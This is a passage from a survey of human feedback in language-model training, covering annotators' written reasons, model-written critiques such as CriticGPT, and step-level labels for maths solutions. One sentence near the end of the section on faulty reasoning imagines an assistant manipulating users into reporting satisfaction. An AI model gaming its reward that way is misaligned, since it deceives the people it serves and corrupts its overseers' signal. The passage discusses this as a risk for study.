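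Inverse constitutional AI, applied to the HelpSteer2 choices, produced a constitution of ten principles about answering clearly and at length, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer." The constitution by Bell and colleagues also covers honesty, kindness and impartiality. When 51 people compared the two, 41 preferred Bell and colleagues' version for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Forty-three rated it higher on moral grounding, and two rated it lower.

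This is weak evidence for the value of written reasons, because the survey statements may account for most of the preference. All 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and these topics rarely appear in the HelpSteer2 reasons. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the new ones scored slightly lower on average on every measure, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. A fairer test would compare five principles inferred from choices with five drawn from reasons for the same choices.

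Bell and colleagues also trained a copy of Mistral 7B, a small language model, on each constitution. The copies scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks, with 62.4% and 62.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 42.3% and 42.7% on a test of social bias. But they gave quite different answers to 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful output. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% of those from the other model. They found attempts to reduce harm or redirect the user in 75% and 37%, respectively.

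The change of constitution therefore affected behaviour that the benchmarks do not measure. The same doubt applies as with the survey, since principles about harm probably caused most of the effect. The training prompts were also designed to elicit unsafe replies, and rewarding a model for the reply that "Directly answers the user's specific request" is risky when the request is dangerous.

A separate question is whether choices alone can identify the reasons behind them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had several language models infer principles from the same PRISM choices. A judge model correctly predicted 65.7% of unseen choices using principles from DeepSeek v3.1 and 66.0% using principles from GPT-4o mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

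The principles had little in common. DeepSeek's list included expressing understanding of the user's concern and attending to relationships. GPT-4o mini's list included inviting the user to elaborate, giving practical advice about cash flow, and not mentioning earlier recipe failures. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the accuracies matched, so the example shows that different explanations can fit equally well, but not how often this happens.

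Much of the predictive accuracy may also come from the judge. Many principles apply to only a few pairs, and when the judge finds no relevant principle, it has to rely on its own preferences. Across all the datasets and models, counting the principles' votes gave the same answer as a judge model only 73% of the time. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time, compared with 81% for one model asked twice. A list of principles is therefore an incomplete account of why people chose as they did, even when it predicts their choices fairly well.

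### What the annotator is there to do

The best way to ask annotators for a reason depends on why their opinions count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence role, they help establish something independent of the designers, such as a fact or the views of a community. In the authority role, they have a say in how the system behaves because they represent the public.

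Coyne suggests wordings for the choice itself but says little about written reasons. The last column of this table extends the argument to them.

| Role | Coyne's wording for the choice | A matching request for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | Name the rule and the part of the response that breaks it |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Say what you know about this and how you checked it |
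| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Say who would object, and why |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Give your own reasons, in whatever terms you like |

When annotators are meant to extend the designers' views, a ranked list of criteria helps the designers check whether annotators applied their rules. The list does harm when the annotators' own views are the authority, because they may care about something the designers left out. Designers who want their own views extended can also discard outliers, but if annotators represent the public, a dissenter's reason may be the most informative one in the dataset.

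By these standards, annotators for both HelpSteer datasets served mostly as extensions of the designers. They also provided some evidence about facts, because they were encouraged to look things up online. Using their reasons to write a constitution for the public gives annotators an authority they were never given in the instructions. Bell and colleagues partly recognise this and say that the people affected should discuss and ratify any constitution their method produces.

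### Is the stated reason the real one?

An annotator who has just rated two responses for helpfulness and correctness will probably explain the preference in those terms, even if something else prompted it. The HelpSteer2 reasons fit this pattern. A language model classified 90.1% of them as mentioning qualities close to the five rating categories. It classified only 1.4% as mentioning whether a response agrees with the user or matches the user's style, although earlier research cited in *HelpSteer2-Preference* found that such factors substantially influence human judgments.

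In the coding part of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators were instructed to check whether code had enough comments, and 38% of their reasons contain words about length or detail, compared with 31% for general prompts. The instruction may explain the difference, or code may vary more in how thoroughly it is explained.

Some influences on a choice, such as which response the annotator read last, are unlikely to appear in any written reason. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The order may have swayed some annotators, though stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.

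Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, verbosity should usually have no direct effect on which response annotators prefer. Yet the reward model trained on the English data picked the correct response over a wrong one 84.6% of the time when both were concise, and only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. For the model trained on other languages, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English annotators may have favored long answers more than the guidelines allowed. Or the longer answers in their data may usually have been better for other reasons, and the model learned to favor length even though the annotators hadn't.

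More direct evidence comes from research on choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they rejected. People often fail to notice and defend a choice they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators also failed to detect swaps in preference data. Reward models learned the resulting errors with no visible change in standard measures of quality. If people can't tell which response they preferred, the reasons they give afterwards are unlikely to reliably reflect why they preferred it.

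Annotators asked to explain a preference may not have had one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the question, or answer without having one. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators' inconsistency had pushed the results in a particular direction, rather than just adding random noise. The study doesn't settle how often written reasons are wrong, since people can form a preference on the spot and still correctly report what caused it.

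The annotator's complaint that the rejected reply was snarky is fairly credible. Tone was not among the ranked criteria, so the reason did not come from the guidelines, and the annotator quoted the offending words. But the preferred response was also much longer, and because the guidelines favoured the shorter response in a tie, someone drawn to the longer one had an incentive to find another reason.

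*Aligning to Illusions* recommends, among other remedies, that annotators state their criteria before they choose. This would make it harder to invent a reason afterwards, but it could also change the choice, much as having to quote a passage changed people's relevance judgments in the study by Kutlu and colleagues.

An annotator's stated reason may not be what caused their choice, and how much this matters depends on the annotator's role. Designers who want their policy applied can accept a reason that correctly cites the policy, even if something else prompted the choice. An annotator who represents the public may also be entitled to stand by a reason they thought of only afterwards. The cause matters more when the choice is used as evidence of which response is true or offensive, because a choice caused by the order of the responses is little evidence of either.

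No published study appears to have run a counterfactual test of preference annotators' stated reasons, although it would be simple. Researchers could remove the request for English from the short reply and ask new annotators to compare the pair. In a separate test, they could add polite filler to the original short reply until it matches the other reply's length. If tone was the real reason, the first change should weaken the preference and the second should leave most of it intact.

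## Written critiques of model output

A critique is easier to check than an annotator's reason for preferring one response, because a reader can look for the fault it describes. The writer of a critique has to find a fault and say where it is, and often how to repair it, whereas a preference justification may mention only a strength, such as a considerate tone. Critique writers can miss real faults or report ones that aren't there, and their instructions affect how often each happens.

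### Three requests for one faulty answer

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. The story's last words reveal that he is Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarise the story's setting. One answer places the story in a medieval kingdom and adds two sentences about the king and the narrator, but leaves out the game.

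Three common requests might produce these critiques, which are invented:

- List every problem: "The answer omits the video game. Its last two sentences are about characters, not the setting. It uses the word 'king' four times."
- Name the most serious problem: "The answer omits the video game."
- Say what to change: "Add that the kingdom is in Minecraft."

The critique written for the first request lists the most faults, but the last one is a quibble, and a writer who runs out of real faults has a reason to add more quibbles. The critique for the second request doesn't mention the off-topic sentences. The one for the third gives an editor enough information to revise the text, but readers have to infer what was wrong.

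The critique in the dataset, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game", identifies both a fault and its fix. The revised answer mentions Minecraft but keeps both sentences about the characters.

### Faults that people missed

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked annotators for a series of critiques of each answer, roughly in descending order of importance. Each critique had to make one specific point, which ruled out remarks like "This answer could be better". Annotators also graded each fault as minor, medium, major or critical, each meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. For summaries, they sometimes also chose a category: coverage (missing information), accuracy, coherence or other.

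Annotators had to write at least one critique of any answer they rated below 7 out of 7. An annotator who only vaguely sensed that something was wrong therefore had to find a fault or give full marks.

The team fine-tuned language models on these critiques and tested whether the models could help people find faults. Annotators wrote as many critiques as they could of summaries of long passages, either alone or with the help of eight model-written critiques. Those with help found about 50% more faults. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 instead of 5.6.

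People might have accepted false critiques. To test this, the team had annotators write misleading summaries, each with a serious, hard-to-spot flaw. Other annotators found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged that 73% of the critiques written without help were valid, compared with 71% of those written with help, so the share of false critiques barely changed.

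Minor faults and faults of coverage increased the most. This fits the instruction to find every possible fault, though omissions may also be common in summaries.

### Detecting a fault and putting it into words

The same models also estimated whether an answer had any fault at all. Their score was

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where "Yes" means that the answer has a fault. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether the models could detect faults that they didn't put into words. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. One way was to take the answer with the lower fault score. The other was to have the model write a critique of each answer, have people judge whether the critiques were valid and how severe the faults were, and take the answer with the less severe fault. If D is the quality of the answers chosen by score and C the quality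 of those chosen by critique, the gap is D − C.

The gap was positive for summaries and for a logic puzzle, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading test. For summaries, it stayed about the same as the models grew. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques.

They also suggest a less worrying reason for the gap. A model might recognise the style of an annotator whose summaries often contain faults. Its score would then predict that a summary is faulty, even though the model has no information about the fault to put in a critique.

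A written critique can also catch faults that a fault score misses. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to detect whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, models trained to write critiques caught the bug about 54% of the time.

### Planted bugs and invented ones

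McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with them. To produce training data, contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The team also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then compared three model-written critiques with one made from their own descriptions.

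The planted bugs gave raters something definite to look for. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained quibbles. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
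- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to identify the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly warned that the function checks only how the path begins, so a folder with a similar name would pass. It also complained that the function opens files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing to them. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT overstated its other complaints about this code.

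The rating criteria determine how a critic balances the risk of missing real bugs against the risk of inventing fake ones. A critic rewarded only for mentioning the planted bug would do best to list everything that might be wrong, while one rewarded only for avoiding fake problems would do best to write almost nothing. McAleese and colleagues trained their reward model on the overall rating, so the balance depended on how contractors weighed the two errors. They told contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, but these aims conflict.

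The team could also shift the balance after training. For each program, it generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λh,

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages that the critique comments on, and λ is a bonus for each comment. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The settings that the team tried gave between two and five comments on average.

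Nobody knows which setting is best for training a coding model on the resulting ratings. Finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that, on code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, though the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and made-up bugs. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone, and they outperformed contractors without help 60% of the time.

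CriticGPT learned about faults from bugs that contractors chose to plant, which differ from the mistakes models tend to make. As a result, it learned to leave out many types of error that occur in ordinary code but were rare among the planted bugs.

### Feedback and revision

Critiques can also improve a model's answers without teaching it to write critiques. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected feedback on summaries of Reddit posts for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. Annotators could word their feedback however they liked, but it had to address the single most important shortcoming of each summary, such as a problem with coverage, accuracy or coherence.

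A version of GPT-3 then wrote five revisions based on the feedback. The team asked the same model whether each revision incorporated the feedback and kept the one with the highest probability of "Yes". Finally, it fine-tuned GPT-3 to maximise

log p(x₁ | c),

where c is the post and x₁ is the chosen revision. The feedback does not appear in this formula. The model learns to write the improved summary directly, and nothing in the training teaches it to state what was wrong with the first one.

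With up to 5,000 examples, this method worked as well as or better than fine-tuning on summaries written by people. When a reward model picked the best of 64 attempts, evaluators preferred the result to a human summary 50.8% of the time. Length may account for some of the improvement. In a test of ways to choose among revisions, asking the model about the feedback beat a random choice 56% of the time, but taking the longest revision beat a random choice 65% of the time.

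Letting annotators word feedback freely also made it harder to choose among revisions. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers wrote the feedback themselves and often described what the ideal summary should contain, so they could pick the revision whose content was most similar to the feedback. With feedback from many annotators, this method did no better than chance, which Scheurer and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the feedback.

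In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators much stricter instructions. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences about how helpful a response was, starting with "The response is" and one of five grades from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". For code, the team encouraged them to say whether it had enough comments and followed good practice.

Annotators are asked to evaluate a response, and an evaluation need not include a fault. One annotator called a response "mostly helpful" and then only praised it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained a model on this feedback, and it learned the same pattern, with much of its output describing a response without criticising it. They worked around this by generating more feedback and keeping the pieces that used words such as "however", "lack" and "improve" most often. Requiring annotators to name a fault might have prevented the problem,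 but would probably have produced more quibbles.

A separate group of annotators edited the responses using the feedback. Some ignored it and made changes of their own, which tended to shorten the response. The researchers inspected these disagreements and found that the feedback was usually right. They suspect the editors avoided acknowledging faults that would take a lot of work to fix.

The team trained one model to write feedback and another to edit. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the two models raised the score of a strong Llama model from 85.0 to 87.0. An editing model trained without feedback scored 84.5, while a similar one trained with feedback scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval, which has simpler requests, the editor trained without feedback scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. Feedback may therefore matter most for hard requests, though the Arena Hard scores have margins of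 error of about 1.5 points either way.

When Wang, Zeng and colleagues prompted the Llama model to criticise and edit its own responses, its feedback was four to five times as long as the trained model's and often called for more detail. With this feedback, the average response grew from about 2,200 characters to 3,600, but the Arena Hard score fell slightly, to 84.6.

With many drafts, pieces of feedback and edits per request, the full system scored 92.7 in March 2025, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4. Training the Llama model on the system's output raised its score from 85.0 to 88.4, with no feedback or editing when it answered. That gain can't be credited to the feedback alone, because the system also used a reward model to choose the best of several edited responses.

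Other projects reward a critic according to the revision that follows. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) bases the critique's reward on how the revised responses compare with the original, so an invented fault lowers the reward only if it makes the revision worse. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics both to give helpful feedback and to judge whether the answer is correct, so an unfounded complaint about a correct answer can lower the critic's reward even if the reviser ignores it.

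### Learning to answer by learning to criticise

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, tested whether writing critiques makes a model better at solving problems. They took 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with answers of poor quality, and had GPT-4o write critiques of the answers. They then trained smaller models to maximise

log P(c | x, y),

where x is the question, y is the answer and c is the critique. In the tests, the models saw only a question and answered it directly.

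The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| What the model learned to write | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no further training) | 37.8% |
| The original answers, over half of them wrong | 35.1% |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4% |
| Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o mini | 52.0% |
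| Critiques by GPT-4o of the model's own answers | 55.1% |
| Shorter critiques by GPT-4o | 55.2% |
| Critiques by GPT-4o of the original answers | 57.1% |

Learning from GPT-4o's critiques worked better than learning from its answers, even though about 20% of 50 sampled critiques contained mistakes. Length explains little of the advantage, since shorter critiques worked nearly as well. However, a critique of a wrong solution may also work out the right one, so the model could have learned partly from those correct solutions. The comparisons also don't vary what GPT-4o was told to include in a critique.

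The trained model gave better answers but did not critique its own work reliably. When Wang, Yue and Chen had it critique and revise its answers, it missed real errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong. It consistently did worse this way than when it answered directly.

The kind of critique that helps depends on the model. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trained a model that already reasoned at length before answering on the short critiques in WebInstruct-CFT, the dataset from *Critique Fine-Tuning*, and this lowered its performance. Training on longer critiques that the model wrote itself made it better at telling right answers from wrong ones and less likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Critiques from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved its criticism further.

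Writers of such critiques sometimes have information that the trained critic will lack. *Double-Checker* (2025) used a model to write critiques containing an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. The model received different prompts for correct and incorrect answers, so the prompt revealed the verdict, much as e-SNLI's writers saw the label before justifying it. A critic trained on these critiques has to reach the verdict without that help.

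In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), reinforcement learning on critiques alone also made a model better at answering, but much less than reinforcement learning on answers did. Training on both gave the best results for answering and for criticising. Critique training therefore seems to work better alongside practice at answering than in place of it. *Critique Fine-Tuning* had found the opposite for imitation, where adding good worked solutions to the critiques lowered accuracy from 57.1% to 54.8%.

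A model may also improve mainly at using criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) separates a model's first answer from the one it gives after feedback from a critic. Feedback can lead a model to correct a mistake or to abandon a correct answer, and the two effects may cancel out. For a four-billion-parameter model, training that took account of both effects raised average accuracy after feedback from 38.2% to 51.5%, while the best other training method reached 41.7%. *ReCrit* attributes the gain more to better use of feedback than to better first answers.

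*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) showed that critiques from a weaker model can help a stronger one. The stronger model made 16 attempts at each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Without critiques, it answered 83.8% of the questions correctly at least once. With critiques, it did so for 90.4%. Single-attempt accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%, so the critiques mostly helped the model get at least one correct answer across its attempts. When the researchers deliberately used the worst critiques, the 16-attempt figure was 83.3%, one question fewer than without critiques.

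## Labels on the steps of a solution

Unlike critiques, step labels don't include reasons, so annotators can produce them quickly and researchers can easily measure how much annotators agree. But the labels depend heavily on the rule for what counts as an acceptable step.

In process supervision, a person or a model judges each step of a solution, usually to a mathematics problem. A process reward model then learns to predict these verdicts. Researchers use its scores to choose the best of several solutions, or as the reward when they train another model by reinforcement learning. Under outcome supervision, only the final answer counts, and a program can often check it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two kinds of reward model by what they predict. An outcome reward model reads a solution and estimates the probability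 that its final answer is correct. A process reward model estimates a probability p_t for each step t, given the problem and the earlier steps. Multiplying these probabilities is a common way to score a solution with n steps:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n.

### What counts as a wrong step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed annotators a word problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a major mistake. The instructions defined this as a step that states something incorrect, or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mistake was labelled "correct", and the mistaken step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect".

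*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses three labels in PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels that OpenAI released. The appendix defines a neutral step as correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and a step that fits neither definition is negative. The main text instead describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Someone who reads only the main text might take a neutral label as a mild warning, when it often marks a harmless step that makes no progress towards the solution.

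The team also published its full instructions, as Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend. It gave labellers about 30 seconds to verify a step and told them to reject any step they would need pencil and paper to check. A correct step that skips several lines of algebra would therefore be labelled negative in PRM800K but correct under the rule of Uesato and colleagues.

In an invented problem, Mia buys four pens at $3 each and a $2 notebook, and pays with a $20 bill. How much change does she get? The right answer is $6, but this solution goes wrong in the middle:

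| Step | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mia buys four pens and a notebook. | Correct | Neutral |
| 2. The pens cost 4 × $3 = $12. | Correct | Positive |
| 3. With the notebook, the total is $12 + $2 = $15. | Incorrect | Negative |
| 4. The change is $20 − $15 = $5. | Incorrect | No label |
| 5. Answer: $5 | Incorrect | No label |

Under both rules, the error is at step 3. Step 4 subtracts correctly, but from the wrong total. Uesato and colleagues label step 4 incorrect because each of their labels covers the whole solution up to that point, while Lightman's labellers would have stopped before reaching it.

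*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models find errors, also asks only for the earliest error. The paper argues that the correctness of later steps is debatable, since a step can follow validly from a wrong value. Other instructions give a rule for these later steps. *PRISM* (2026), for example, prompts its verifier to reject any later step that depends on a wrong one.

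Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first error to keep the comparison with outcome supervision fair, since further labels would have given process supervision a larger advantage in information. Stopping there also keeps the labelling work similar for the two methods, because a person who can't check the final answer has to look for a mistake anyway. In an early phase, labellers could write their own step when all the model's suggestions were wrong, and then continue, but the solutions often got stuck in endless neutral steps or needed constant correction.

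The teams differed on how much help to give labellers. Lightman and colleagues gave them the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid favouring one path to it. Zheng and colleagues gave reference solutions to their labellers, who had doctoral-level expertise but still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. Uesato and colleagues also provided reference solutions, and asked annotators to write a corrected version of the faulty step. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even though the model was following a different, valid approach. The team stopped asking for corrections, partly because agreement was harder to measure on written corrections than on labels.

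### Whether neutral is good enough

Neutral labels let Lightman and colleagues postpone the decision about what to do with borderline steps. That decision can change which solution wins. Suppose a process reward model assigns these probabilities to the steps of two invented solutions:

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A, step 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Solution A, step 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
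| Solution B, step 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Solution B, step 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

If neutral steps are acceptable, A scores (0.9 + 0.1) × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.90 and B scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If they are not, A scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and B still scores 0.72. The ranking reverses even though the labels and the model are the same.

The choice made little difference to the number of right answers. Lightman and colleagues had their reward model pick one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. It picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems when neutral steps counted as acceptable and 77.4% when they did not. When the researchers scored each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%.

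This test checks only the final answer, so picking a brisk solution gives the same result as picking one that keeps restating the problem, as long as both answers are right. Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show whether the treatment of neutral steps would change how such a model writes.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

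Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, did measure the reasoning itself, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. The final-answer error is the share of problems that a model gets wrong. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains at least one wrong step, according to annotators. The team estimated trace error from 200 correctly answered problems per model.

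In the most outcome-based method, the model saw five worked examples, attempted each training problem 96 times and trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. It then repeated the cycle. In the main process-based method, the model imitated solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

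| What the model trained on | Selection at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own attempts with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own attempts with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Its own attempts, chosen by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
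| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the first two rows, the kind of supervision made little difference to how often the models were right, but the model trained only to give right answers gave faulty reasoning much more often.

One of the faulty solutions concerns a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the right answer, 12.

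Annotators often disagreed about such cases. The trace error of 19.8% is an average. It falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both annotators find it, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. This range overlaps with the range for the second row (4.8% to 18.0%). Cohen's kappa was only 0.34 for judging whether a whole solution with a right answer was sound, compared with 0.915 for locating the first error in the training data. However, the team had removed annotators who often disagreed with others before measuring the higher figure. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear mistake, while faults behind a right answer are subtler. Carelessness is a less likely cause of the disagreement, because only 21 of 91 candidates had passed the qualifying test.

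A wrong step before a right answer also doesn't show how the model found the answer. The calculation with the masks was correct, and only the sentence around it was absurd. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning at all.

The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions matched human labels of individual steps 85% of the time, more often than they matched its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. This would explain why selection by an outcome reward model cut the trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. The process reward model added little, but it was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions. The team warns that the finding may not extend beyond mathematics, where faulty reasoning seldom leads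 to the right answer. In other fields, bad conduct can produce a good result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

### Many more labels on harder problems

PRM800K covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, written by a model based on GPT-4. A process reward model trained on it chose better solutions than an outcome reward model did, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

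However, the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues had mostly shown labellers solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer. Lightman and colleagues estimate that selecting solutions this way makes labelling 2.6 times as efficient. The outcome reward model learned from a random sample of solutions.

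They therefore ran a controlled comparison, training three series of small reward models on the same solutions, with the large process reward model in place of human labellers. One series received step labels, another a single verdict from the large model on each solution, and the last the result of checking the final answer. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. The large model's single verdicts also beat answer checking. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, which the large model can reject but an answer check accepts.

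Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers between process and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to scale, because in their own results a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels. They also argue that process supervision should make models' reasoning easier to follow, since it rewards steps that people endorse. The argument is reasonable, particularly given the 30-second rule, but their experiments tested only how well reward models select among finished solutions.

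### Two meanings of a good step

Because human labels are expensive, researchers often estimate them. In a method called Math-Shepherd, a model continues a solution several times from a given step, and a program checks the answers. The estimate for step t is

q_t = (continuations from step t that reach the correct answer) / (all continuations from step t).

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step and either trained on q_t itself or counted a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeded. They point out that q_t measures the chance of future success, whereas a human label records whether the current step is correct.

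The two can differ in either direction. If one of eight continuations from step 3 of Mia's problem computes $12 + $2 as $14 and answers $6, step 3 counts as correct, although it is wrong under both human rules. A flawless first step in an olympiad problem counts as wrong if all eight of the model's attempts to finish the problem fail. A different model might finish it, which would change the label for the same step.

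For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from 12 language models and had at least three experts look for the first error in each. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with a faulty step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH (the last two are sets of olympiad-level problems). Part of the increase may come from the annotation rule, which also counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. Such gaps are more likely in hard problems than in grade-school arithmetic. The researchers also discarded about 30% of the solutions because annotators could not agree. Even so, the trend suggests that a right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning on easy problems but poor evidence on hard ones. This may be why the outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues worked so well on GSM8K.

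*ProcessBench* scores a model by

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources. They compared F1 with the accuracy of the final answers when each reward model picked the best of eight solutions.

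| Source of the labels | Labelled solutions | *ProcessBench* F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Estimates from continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite order. Zhang and colleagues explain that the best-of-eight test counts a right answer however the solution reached it, so a reward model can accept bad reasoning without lowering its score. The differences in the best-of-eight column are small, though, and a simple majority vote did better than all three sources, with 66.2%. *ProcessBench* somewhat favours PRM800K, because human experts marked the errors in *ProcessBench* by a rule similar to PRM800K's.

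The comparison between the judge and the estimates is cleaner because both were used to label the same solutions. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on the estimates accepted 41.3% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. This gap would be expected if many correct steps in hard problems had received negative labels because the continuations failed.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the estimates agreed on where the error was. About 40% remained, and training on them worked about as well on *ProcessBench* as training on all of the judge's labels. They released two models trained on more data filtered this way, which scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. When a solution had the right answer but a faulty step, the smaller model found the error 53.9% of the time on average, compared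 with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K and 3.8% for one trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

Some reward models from other teams appeared to have stopped evaluating individual steps and become closer to outcome reward models, despite their step-by-step format. In four of them, the lowest score in a solution fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, more than 40% of the time.

### Verifiers that write a reason first

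Most of these reward models output only numbers. Since 2025, many verifiers have been generative, like the HelpSteer3 reward models. They write a reason before judging each step, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes. Their training data contains justifications again, but the instructions and filters often set low standards for these justifications.

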